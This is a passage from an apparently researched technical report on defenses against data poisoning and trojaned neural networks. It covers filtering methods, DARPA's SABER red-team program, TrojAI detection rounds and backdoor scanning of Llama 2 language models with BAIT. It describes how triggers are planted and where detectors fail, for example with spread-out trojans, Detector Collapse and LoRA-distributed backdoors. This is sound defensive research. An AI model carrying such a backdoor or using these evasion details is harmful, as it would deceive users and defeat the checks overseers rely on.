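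For comparison, Armory's users can also run the same test on unpoisoned data, or on poisoned data with the filter switched off. They can also use what Armory calls a perfect filter, which removes exactly the poisoned examples. No real defense could do this, because it requires the attacker's list of those examples, but it gives the best result that filtering could achieve. If a network trained after perfect filtering scores 92% on clean images and one trained after a real filter scores 88%, the real filter has lowered accuracy by four points by discarding good examples or leaving poisoned ones.

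The 30 good images that the filter in the example discarded may not be a random sample. If most were taken at night, the new network will have been trained on few speed limit signs in the dark and may do badly on them, even though its average accuracy hardly changes. Armory can use a second model to compute fairness scores that reveal such damage. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias of the Final Model* tested several defenses for this problem and found that many of them protected against poisoning but made the model perform worse on some groups of examples.

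### Looking for two populations in one class

After the attack, real speed limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square have the same label, but they tend to produce different activity inside a network. Two of the best-known filters, both in ART, look for this difference. Both require training a network on the poisoned data first.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the examples of a class differ most. Let $r_i$ be the list of neuron activities that example $i$ produces in a late layer, and let $\bar r$ be the average over the class. The filter finds the direction $v$, of length 1, that maximizes

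$$\sum_i \big(v\cdot(r_i-\bar r)\big)^2$$

and gives each example the score

$$\tau_i = \big(v\cdot(r_i-\bar r)\big)^2$$

Examples far from the average in this direction get high scores. If the defender expects at most $k$ poisoned examples in a class, the filter removes the $1.5k$ examples with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

For example, a class might contain ten images, eight real and two poisoned. Along $v$, the real images are all at 0 and the poisoned ones at 5. The average is 1, so each real image scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and each poisoned one scores $(5-1)^2 = 16$. With $k = 2$, the filter removes three images, the two poisoned ones and one real one.

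The filter can fail when the poisoned share is small. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the poisoned images lie a distance $d$ from the clean ones, the gap contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in its direction. That is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 25 = 4$ in the example, but about 0.25 with 1% poisoned. If real speed limit signs vary more than that between day and night, $v$ will point along the difference between day and night, and the filter will remove night photographs and leave the poisoned ones in.

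Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), divides each class into two groups. It condenses the activity in the network's last hidden layer to a short list of numbers $z_i$ for each example and looks for two centers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that minimize

$$\sum_i \min\big(\|z_i-\mu_1\|^2,\ \|z_i-\mu_2\|^2\big)$$

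The usual method, k-means, starts with two guessed centers, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

K-means splits any class in two, poisoned or not, so the defender still has to decide whether the split means anything. One clue is size, since poisoned examples usually form a small minority, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly. Another is how well the groups separate. Let $a$ be an example's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. Its silhouette score is

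$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ the score is 0.75, which suggests two distinct groups. With $a = 3$ and $b = 4$ it is 0.25, and the split is probably arbitrary.

The defender can also train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. If it classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the labels were false. This check cannot expose a clean-label attack like the one in TrojAI's malware rounds, because the labels in such an attack are correct.

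In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2023) call two groups of examples incompatible if training on one does not improve a network's results on the other. For example, training on ordinary stop signs does not help a network learn to label stop signs with a square as speed limits, or vice versa. The method divides the training set into groups so that training on each improves results only on that group, and the defender discards the poisoned group. In tests on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it lowered the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2%, and accuracy on clean traffic signs hardly changed.

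### When poison looks like an ordinary feature

All these filters assume that poisoned examples differ from natural ones in some particular way. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that some such assumption is unavoidable. If nearly every photograph of a tennis ball in a training set is labeled "dog", an attacker may have added those photographs to make a tennis ball work as a trigger, or dog owners may have taken them while playing fetch. The two training sets can be identical, and so can the networks trained on them, so a defender who knows nothing else about the data's origin cannot tell the two cases apart.

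Ex-Ray addressed the same difficulty in TrojAI's trained models by assuming that a natural trigger uses the features that normally separate two classes. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning the one whose effect on the network grows most with each additional example containing it. An attacker has reason to make the trigger strong, because the network must learn from only a few poisoned examples to let it override everything else in the image.

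To find this feature, they train the network many times on random parts of the data and record how well each network does on every example. From these records they estimate a number $W_{ij}$ for each pair of examples, which is how much including example $j$ in training helps the network give example $i$ its assigned label. Two altered stop signs help each other a lot, because hardly anything else in the data teaches the network about the yellow square. Two ordinary speed limit signs help each other very little, because hundreds of others teach the same thing. In simplified form, the defender then looks for the group $G$ of a given size that maximizes

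$$\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in G} W_{ij}$$

If adding any one of ten altered signs raises the score of each of the others by 0.4, the total over all 90 ordered pairs is 36. For ten ordinary signs that raise each other's scores by 0.01, the total is 0.9. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this kind of search finds the poisoned examples when their assumption holds, and they report that it works in practice. However, it takes far more computation than a filter that needs one trained network. The assumption can fail if an attacker accepts a weak trojan or if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger.

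### Outvoting the poison

A developer can also leave poisoned examples in the training data and limit how much of the final system they can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its content, so adding a poisoned image changes only one part and can corrupt at most one model.

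Suppose there are 50 models, and on one photograph 31 of them vote for "stop sign", 14 for "speed limit" and 5 for "yield". In the worst case, each poisoned image moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up. Eight of them would leave "stop sign" ahead by 23 to 22, while nine would put "speed limit" ahead by 23 to 22. The answer for this photograph is therefore certain to survive eight added images, however cleverly the attacker designed them. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, and a tie counts as a loss, the number is

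$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is $(31-14-1)/2 = 8$. Replacing an existing image counts as two changes, because the old image leaves one part and the new one may enter another, so the guarantee covers four replacements.

The same calculation works for a photograph that contains a trigger. If the 50 models vote 31 to 14 on a stop sign with a yellow square, then eight or fewer poisoned images cannot have changed the answer. The answer could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the effect of poisoning.

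More parts mean more votes and potentially larger margins, but each model learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On handwritten digits, which a network can learn from few examples, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against nine. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so an attacker who poisons 1% of one class adds about 50 images. That is well beyond the guarantee, though the vote may still be correct.

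### SABER and systems in the field

DARPA's next program on attacks against AI consists of attacking military systems, which GARD excluded. The program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), opened to applicants in March 2025 and is managed by Nathaniel Bastian, a lieutenant colonel in the U.S. Army. DARPA's *SABER* describes the aim as building a model "red team", a group that plays the attacker, for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

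Laboratory tests usually give the attacker full control of the input and a copy of the model's weights. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) treats the resulting success rates as an upper limit that real-world attacks may never reach. A patch placed outdoors has to work from changing angles and distances, in bad weather and through glare. SABER's red team also gets no passwords, model weights or sensor access in advance, so it has to break in before it can use a method that requires them.

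Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testing had been "overly focused on the model". Slides by Bastian (2025) mark the other places where an attacker could get in. The attacker could arrange scenes in front of the cameras that collect training data, or alter the data in the database. An attacker who reached the model could also change it directly. Once the system is in use, the attacker could show it a trigger or an evasion patch, or interfere with its sensors electronically.

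The exercises still cover poisoning because they include a system for retraining the models. DARPA describes, for example, an attacker who breaks into the store of training data for a vehicle's vision system and alters the data so that the retrained model does badly in one particular environment. The model still does well on the test range, so the army that owns the vehicle would have no reason to suspect it. The environment then works much like a trigger, but nobody has to place a physical object, such as a sticker, on the battlefield.

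SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four one-week experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Companies under contract supply the attack tools, other DARPA and government projects supply the vehicles and drones, and a government team carries out the attacks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the program to discriminative AI, which classifies or locates things instead of generating text or images, so language models are out of scope.

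SABER's score measures the red team:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights $\theta$ add up to 1. The goal is for the last experiment in each exercise to score 40% higher than the first.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost. In the first experiment, the red team slows a vehicle to 60% of its normal speed, with time and cost both at 0.5. The sum is $0.36 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.56$, and the score is 1.79. A 40% improvement requires a sum of 0.40. The team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to a third of its normal speed, or by reducing time and cost to 0.1 each with the vehicle still at 60% of its normal speed. The score can therefore rise without the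 attack doing more damage, so anyone assessing the vehicle's vulnerability has to look at $P$ separately.

DARPA awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received a contract worth up to $4.7 million that runs until the end of January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, records 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to work with Scientific Systems Company on developing attacks that work in the physical world.

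If the 24-month schedule began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. DARPA expected some of the work to be classified as Secret, so the public may never learn how well the attacks worked.

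## Object detectors, game agents and malware classifiers, 2022 to 2024: reading the weights

From the summer of 2022, TrojAI's rounds covered object detectors, malware classifiers and game-playing agents. Teams using trigger inversion had to design a new search for each task, because a search for a patch of pixels doesn't work on a PDF file. Weight analysis reads only a model's stored numbers, so the same software can examine an object detector and a malware classifier. In most of these rounds, weight analysis separated trojaned from clean models almost perfectly, but one version did no better than guessing in the object-detection round of February 2023.

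### Summaries of each layer

The simplest form of weight analysis looks only at a classifier's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies the features it has found in an image by the weights in a row and adds up the results to get the score for that class. In most network designs the features cannot be negative. A global trigger has to push every kind of image into the target class, whatever other features the image contains, so training tends to pile up positive weights in the target class's row. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, showed that this row often stands out in trojaned networks. Their group at the University of California San Diego adds up the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q test for a single outlier:

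$$Q = \frac{x_{\text{largest}} - x_{\text{second largest}}}{x_{\text{largest}} - x_{\text{smallest}}}$$

If the sums for five classes are 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.1, then $Q = 2.5/3.0 = 0.83$, which points to a trojan in the fifth class. If the largest sum were 2.8, $Q$ would be only 0.29. The test can run on a single model, but labelled models help to set the cut-off, because the natural variation between rows differs between network designs. The test suits global triggers, because a trojan that affects only stop signs is much less likely to make the target class's row stand out.

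Other teams summarized every layer and trained a second AI model to work out which summaries matter. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of each layer's weights, along with measures of how lopsided their distribution is and how many extreme values it has. ICSI also used singular values. A layer's weights form a matrix, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are these amounts. One summary derived from them is

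$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A layer with singular values 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 3. If the values are 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. A strong response to a trigger might produce such a direction. The summaries of all the layers go into a classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. The classifier is trained on models labelled as trojaned or clean.

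It is hard to say what these classifiers learn. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether trojaned models have larger weights, which might be expected because they must react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the Frobenius norm of each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) in image classifiers from the September 2022 round. The average norms of trojaned and clean models overlapped too much to tell the two apart. However, a random forest that received each layer's norm separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms clearly contain some trace of the trojan, but Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for it.

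### A linear detector

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton Labs, then dropped the summaries and used the weights themselves. They write out all the weights of a model as one long list $T$ and calculate the probability of a trojan as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W\cdot T+b)}}$$

Here $W$ contains one coefficient for each weight, and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the $W$ and $b$ that minimize the cross-entropy on labelled models. If each model is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, the detector is a flat surface with the trojaned models on one side and the clean ones on the other.

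With so many dimensions, false patterns are easy to find. Suppose ten trojaned and ten clean models each have 40 million weights that vary at random. The chance that a particular weight is higher in every trojaned model than in every clean one, or lower in every one, is 1 in 92,378. About 430 of the 40 million weights would therefore separate the 20 models perfectly by chance, but would not help classify a new model. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number of such weights falls below one millionth. In practice, Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same network design.

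The detector selects weights in two stages. It first trains a small classifier on each block of weights and keeps the 25 blocks whose classifiers do best on held-out models. Without this step, a text model's token table, with perhaps 20 million weights, could crowd out a more informative layer of 64 weights. The detector then calculates the ROC-AUC of each remaining weight by itself and keeps the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUCs are farthest from 0.5. A weight with an ROC-AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because its value is reliably lower in trojaned models.

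Most models in these rounds were fine-tuned copies of published networks, so the detector can also subtract the published weights. It then divides each block of differences by its standard deviation. Suppose three published weights are 0.50, −0.30 and 0.20. One copy has 0.51, −0.30 and 0.19, and another has 0.54, −0.30 and 0.16. The differences are (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (0.04, 0, −0.04). The second copy changed in the same direction but four times as much, perhaps because it was trained for longer, and the division makes the two sets of differences identical. Subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models of round 15.

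### Neurons in a different order

The linear detector compares the first weight of one model with the first weight of the next, which makes sense only if the two weights do the same job. In models trained from different random starts they usually don't. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ and two neurons:

$$y = v_1\,\phi(w_1 x) + v_2\,\phi(w_2 x)$$

Network A has $w = (3, 1)$ and $v = (2, -1)$. Network B has $w = (1, 3)$ and $v = (-1, 2)$. The two neurons have swapped places, so both networks give the same output for every input, even though their lists of weights look quite different.

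Suppose a trojan raises the 3 to a 4. A detector trained on networks like A will check whether the first weight is above 3.5, so it will miss the trojan in a network like B, where the raised weight comes second. Even ten neurons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders.

Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting each block of weights by size. Both clean networks then become (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and both trojaned ones become (1, 4) and (−1, 2), so the detector only needs to check the second number. Sorting also loses information. A network with $w = (3, 1)$ and $v = (-1, 2)$ computes a different function from A and B, but sorting makes it indistinguishable from them.

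The clearest test used models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate academic contest whose organizers trained image classifiers from random weights. There were 250 labelled models for each task.

| Task | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

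In another experiment, Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing-image classifiers from random weights, with two kinds of trigger. They trained the sorted detector on models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with the other. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the unsorted detector. So different triggers can leave similar traces in the weights, at least in small networks that do the same task.

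In fine-tuned models, the neurons mostly keep the places they had in the published network, so sorting only loses information. On round 15, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The results for the game agents are puzzling because, according to Huster and colleagues, the agents started from random weights, yet the detector scored 1.00 on the first set and 0.89 on the second without sorting, and sorting improved neither score.

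SRI International tried to keep more of the information by designing a neural network whose answer cannot depend on the order of its inputs. A general quadratic function of three numbers, with a coefficient for every ordered pair, has 13 coefficients. If the result has to be the same for every order of the three numbers, only four remain:

$$f = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

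SRI stacked layers built from such sums and extended the idea to the rows and columns of a matrix. On the PDF malware classifiers, a network given the raw weights reached an ROC-AUC of 0.80, while one given histograms of the weights and eigenvalues reached 0.67. The raw-weight version was impractical for larger models because ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. ICSI's ready-made statistics, which mostly don't depend on the order of the weights either, scored 0.99 on the same round.

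### Scores in rounds 10 to 18

The table shows ROC-AUCs. The last column gives the best leaderboard result by a team other than Peraton Labs, as Huster and colleagues recorded it in 2024.

| Round | Task | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear weights (Peraton Labs) | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection, everyday photographs | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
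| 12 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection, mixed images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | LavaWorld | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | LavaWorld, random lava | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Botnet traffic | 0.72 | – | – |

Peraton Labs used one method for all its rounds, while its competitors usually tailored theirs to each round. However, the linear results come from the most reliable of seven configurations, which makes them look slightly better than they should.

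Both methods also need labelled models similar to the one being examined. The linear detector had trouble with round 9, the mixed text round of January 2022, where 210 training models covered nine combinations of task and network design, or about 23 for each. Even after Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training set, the average ROC-AUC on the holdout models was only 0.77. To check one model with this method, a buyer would first have to train dozens of clean and trojaned models of the same design, which is feasible for a small malware classifier but expensive for a large object detector.

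### The object detectors of February 2023

Round 13 used models that had less in common than those in round 10. In round 10, NIST had trained all the object detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The models used two network designs, and their trojans either mislabeled a box or deleted it. For round 13, NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists three designs (SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR). Some of the models detected invented road signs in street scenes, including scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and others detected objects in aerial photographs. The trojans could mislabel, delete, move or add a box, and some had conditional triggers.

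NIST wanted to find out how detectors cope with different kinds of images and whether a trojan is harder to find in a network with spare capacity, meaning one that is larger than its task requires. According to Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, the new models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
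| SRI, gradients | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Peraton Labs, linear weights | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| ICSI, weight statistics | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| SRI, misclassification counts | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Purdue, ODSCAN | 0.93 | 0.28 |

SRI's gradient method adds candidate triggers to the inputs and records how training on them would change the weights. It had scored 0.90 on the image classifiers of round 11, but here the candidates may not have set off any trojans. SRI's other method also uses candidate triggers, but counts how often the model mistakes objects of one class for another. ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion, was the only entry to meet the program's old cross-entropy goal.

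The linear detector's score fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52. Huster and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the training and test models, which had different triggers and came from different distributions. The number of examples probably mattered too. The 121 training models included about 40 of each network design, somewhat fewer than the method needs. If half were trojaned, there were only about five trojaned examples for each combination of design and trojan effect. A model's weights also depend on whether it was trained on, for example, aerial photographs or road signs, and a classifier can easily mistake this variation for signs of a trojan. Trigger inversion is less affected by such variation because it runs a new search on every model.

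In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) also argue that variety hurts trained classifiers, but part of their evidence is doubtful. They suspected that the winner of round 10, which beat ODSCAN by 0.963 to 0.951, relied partly on such a classifier, and that its score fell to 0.763 in round 13. Purdue later described the round 10 winner as a customized version of ODSCAN from its own group, so the scores of 0.963 and 0.763 probably belong to different detectors. The linear detector is better evidence because Peraton Labs ran the same method in both rounds.

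### From 50 hours to seven minutes

Trigger inversion is much harder for an object detector than for a classifier because the trojan can affect boxes as well as labels. A photograph of 300 × 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes. The search has to cover the possible locations of the trigger, the classes the trojan might produce, and the possible locations of the affected box. With 80 classes, this makes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ combinations, not counting the trigger's possible colors. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in round 10, where NIST's limit was ten minutes.

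ODSCAN uses how object detectors work internally. An SSD model always produces 8,732 candidate boxes, each with a probability for every class and for "background". It then discards boxes with low confidence and, where boxes for the same class overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident one. About eight boxes remain on COCO photographs. The discarded boxes cover the image so densely that almost any region has one that roughly fits it.

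A trojan that appears to move a box from one side of a car to the other actually makes the model classify the original box as background and a hidden box nearby as a car. Deleting an object means changing "car" to "background", and adding one means the reverse. ODSCAN can therefore treat all four effects in round 13 as misclassification. It works on the candidate boxes before the model discards any, because discarding is all-or-nothing and gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

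To reduce the number of classes, ODSCAN pastes random patches on or near objects and records how the class scores change. A trojaned model has learned to switch from the source class to the target class after a small change, so even a random patch tends to raise the target's score. ODSCAN keeps the five pairs of source and target classes with the highest scores. It tries triggers only on or near the affected object, since triggers farther away rarely have a consistent effect.

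The search for each pair begins by pushing all the relevant boxes toward the target class at once. Most of them will never change, and their influence drowns out the few that can. After this warm-up, ODSCAN minimizes, in simplified form,

$$\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how far box $i$ is from the target class and $c_i$ is the model's current confidence that the box belongs to that class. If one box has reached a confidence of 0.2 and another is at 0.001, the first now has 200 times the weight. In an example from round 13, the error hardly fell during 20 passes of warm-up and then dropped sharply in the ten passes that followed.

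Some trojans respond only to a trigger of exactly the right shape, and an ordinary search tends to return scattered specks. ODSCAN therefore confines the patch to a polygon with movable corners. A pixel is either inside the polygon or outside it, which again gives gradient descent no slope, so ODSCAN replaces the sharp edge with a smooth one:

$$H(v) = \tfrac12\tanh(\gamma v) + \tfrac12$$

Here $v$ is positive on the inner side of an edge and negative on the outer side. With $\gamma = 10$, a point at $v = 0.1$ has a value of 0.88 and a point at $v = -0.1$ has 0.12. The mask is the product of the values for the four edges.

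Clean object detectors also have natural weaknesses, and a patch that exploits one can fool the model on more than half of the images. Such patches usually leave the model less confident in the wrong class than a planted trigger would. ODSCAN reports a trojan only if a patch works on at least 60% of the images and the model's confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. In a test with 24 models, the confidence check improved accuracy by more than eight points.

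ODSCAN correctly classified about 95% of models from the two rounds, compared with 56 to 62% for four older inversion methods, including *Neural Cleanse* and ABS. The whole scan took 430.8 seconds per model in round 13.

ODSCAN's shortcuts assume a small patch that turns one class into another near the trigger. The Detector Collapse attack violates this assumption because its trigger disrupts detection across the whole scene from any position. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ODSCAN fails on such attacks. The paper's own detector, DistScan, runs a model on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the confident candidate boxes. If pedestrians make up 30% of the objects in the training data but 45% of these boxes, something may have distorted the model. In tests on 288 models,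 DistScan classified 97% correctly on average. This is a best case, because Wang and colleagues set the cut-off to maximize accuracy on the same models. DistScan also requires the class frequencies of the training data, which a vendor may not supply. Unlike ODSCAN, it does not need the model's weights, which *ODPure* (2026) notes are unavailable to customers who use a model through an online service.

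### Game agents that don't avoid lava

SRI's detector for game agents neither reads the weights nor looks for a trigger. It examines how an agent reacts to small changes in ordinary situations. In LavaWorld, the agent's network turns the squares in view into a score for each action. Let $x_k$ be one of the input numbers and $z_a$ the score for action $a$. The detector calculates

$$J_{ak} = \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_k}$$

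which is how much the score would change if that input rose slightly. The table of these values for all actions and inputs is called the Jacobian.

Suppose an input rises when the square ahead looks more like lava. In a clean agent, that rise should lower the score for stepping forward, so the entry might be −4. A trojaned agent has also collected rewards for stepping into lava while the trigger was present. In an example from SRI, the trojaned agent showed none of the negative reactions that kept the clean agent out of the lava, even without the trigger.

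SRI collects the Jacobians of the agent's action scores and of its estimate of future reward in many ordinary game situations. It adds a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. A small neural network, trained on labelled agents, then combines the data from all the situations, regardless of their order.

The signature's ROC-AUC was 0.99 on the first LavaWorld round and, without any tuning, 0.98 on the second, which had a different trigger. The linear detector fell from 1.00 to 0.89, even though it was trained on models from the new round. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the signature method works on modified network designs. Both rounds use the same basic game, though, so these results don't show whether the signature would work in a different kind of game.

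### Malware classifiers

The first malware round opened in December 2022 (Majurski, 2022, *cyber-pdf-dec2022 is Live on the Leaderboard*). Its models classified PDF files as malicious or harmless. NIST supplied 120 labelled models, half of them trojaned, in a small set of network designs. These conditions suit weight analysis, and ICSI's statistics reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99 with a cross-entropy of 0.15. Their software took only about ten minutes for the whole round. SRI's gradient method, which uses candidate triggers, scored 0.91.

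ICSI's result for the Android malware round was just as good, with an ROC-AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.11. On network traffic, the ROC-AUC dropped to 0.72 and the cross-entropy was 0.97. That cross-entropy is worse than guessing would give, so the detector must have been confidently wrong about some models. For the March 2024 version of this task, NIST used ResNet18 and ResNet34, which are image networks with millions of weights, to separate harmless packets from the commands that criminals send to hijacked computers. These networks are large for a choice between two answers, and their spare capacity may have contributed to the weak result. Another possible cause is a shortage of labelled models, if ICSI's score refers to the first network-traffic set, which had only 48, rather than the larger corrected set.

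### Larger models

ICSI also tested the effect of model size, keeping the data and the type of trigger the same, and found that its detector became less accurate as the models grew. ICSI's explanation is that a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes in a large network but requires a few large changes in a small one, which are easier to notice.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a trojan has to raise the input of one neuron by 1, and that $n$ weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, share the work equally. Each weight then changes by $1/n$. If the same weight normally varies by $s = 0.01$ from one model to the next, ten weights change by 0.1 each, ten times the normal variation. With 10,000 weights the change is 0.0001 each, a hundredth of the normal variation. A detector can add up the evidence from all the weights, but even if it knew exactly which ones to add,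 the signal compared with the noise would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\cdot(1/n)}{s} = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

This is about 32 for ten weights and only 1 for 10,000.

The experiment does not prove that size is the cause. Larger models provide more features, so a classifier trained on a fixed number of labelled examples is more likely to learn accidental patterns. Network designs also differ in ways unrelated to size. ICSI notes that trojans may be easier to detect in networks like ResNet than in those like VGG, an older design. Round 13 does not establish the cause either, because NIST changed the images, the network designs and the trojan effects along with the spare capacity.

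The linear detector's results are mixed evidence for the spare-capacity explanation. On question answering in round 9, it did worse on RoBERTa than on the less complex DistilBERT and Electra, as the explanation predicts. But in round 11 it scored lower on MobileNet (0.96), a much smaller network designed for phones, than on ResNet models (1.00) or vision transformers (0.98). Those models were fine-tuned copies of published networks, which may have mattered more than their size. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make trojans easier to detect by using networks no larger than the task requires, but they did not test this.

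## The language-model rounds of 2024

In April 2024 TrojAI expanded to the kind of language model behind today's chatbots. Most detectors for the earlier text classifiers tried each possible answer in turn as the attacker's target, but a language model that writes its own replies has no short list of answers to try. Its trojan might produce a propaganda slogan, a malicious link or a command that deletes a database, so a detector must search without a known target.

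### Two sets of models

For the April round, NIST fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on undisclosed English text. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes the triggers as "call and response", meaning that a certain word or phrase in the prompt makes the model give a certain reply. Half of the models were trojaned.

NIST retrained all the weights in half of the models. In the other half it used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

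$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they have only 65,536 weights. An attacker can therefore distribute a trojan as a small file that people add to a model they already have.

The test set had 12 models, and detectors had 30 minutes for each. According to the final report, there were also 12 training models, but NIST lists only two, both trojaned, and refers participants to the public repository Hugging Face for clean ones. The set was revised, which may explain the difference. In the malware rounds, teams had trained classifiers to separate trojaned from clean models, but two examples were hardly enough for that.

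The October set had 11 training models and 136 test models, all fine-tuned by NIST to follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. The 147 models take up 317.7 GB in total, or about 2.2 GB each, compared with 12.7 GB each in April. That is too small for full copies of models with several billion weights, so NIST probably used much smaller models or stored many of them as LoRA files. NIST has since published the October test models, and its April data record includes the April test models, so other researchers can repeat both tests.

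### Two unknowns in one search

Trigger inversion requires a specific wrong answer as its target. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible seven-token replies.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to search for the trigger and the reply together. If a candidate trigger is close to the real one, the model should give the same reply to different prompts. The search therefore adjusts the trigger until the first token of the reply is the same for all prompts, then does the same for the second token, and so on. But a change that makes a new token match across prompts can stop the earlier tokens from matching. In a test on a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods, including Purdue's own DBS, still had an error of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real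 trigger and reply.

### Following the reply from its first word

BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target), a detector from Purdue, the University of Utah and the University of Massachusetts, searches only for the reply the attacker wants the model to give, not for the trigger. It uses a side effect of how language models learn to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier tokens of the reply.

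Suppose an attacker poisons 1,000 of 100,000 training examples so that the reply is "Click this link now", and only one ordinary reply starts with "Click". Then 1,000 of the 1,001 replies that start with "Click" continue with "this link now". If a defender asks an ordinary question and starts the reply with "Click", the model will therefore probably add "this link now", even though the question contains no trigger.

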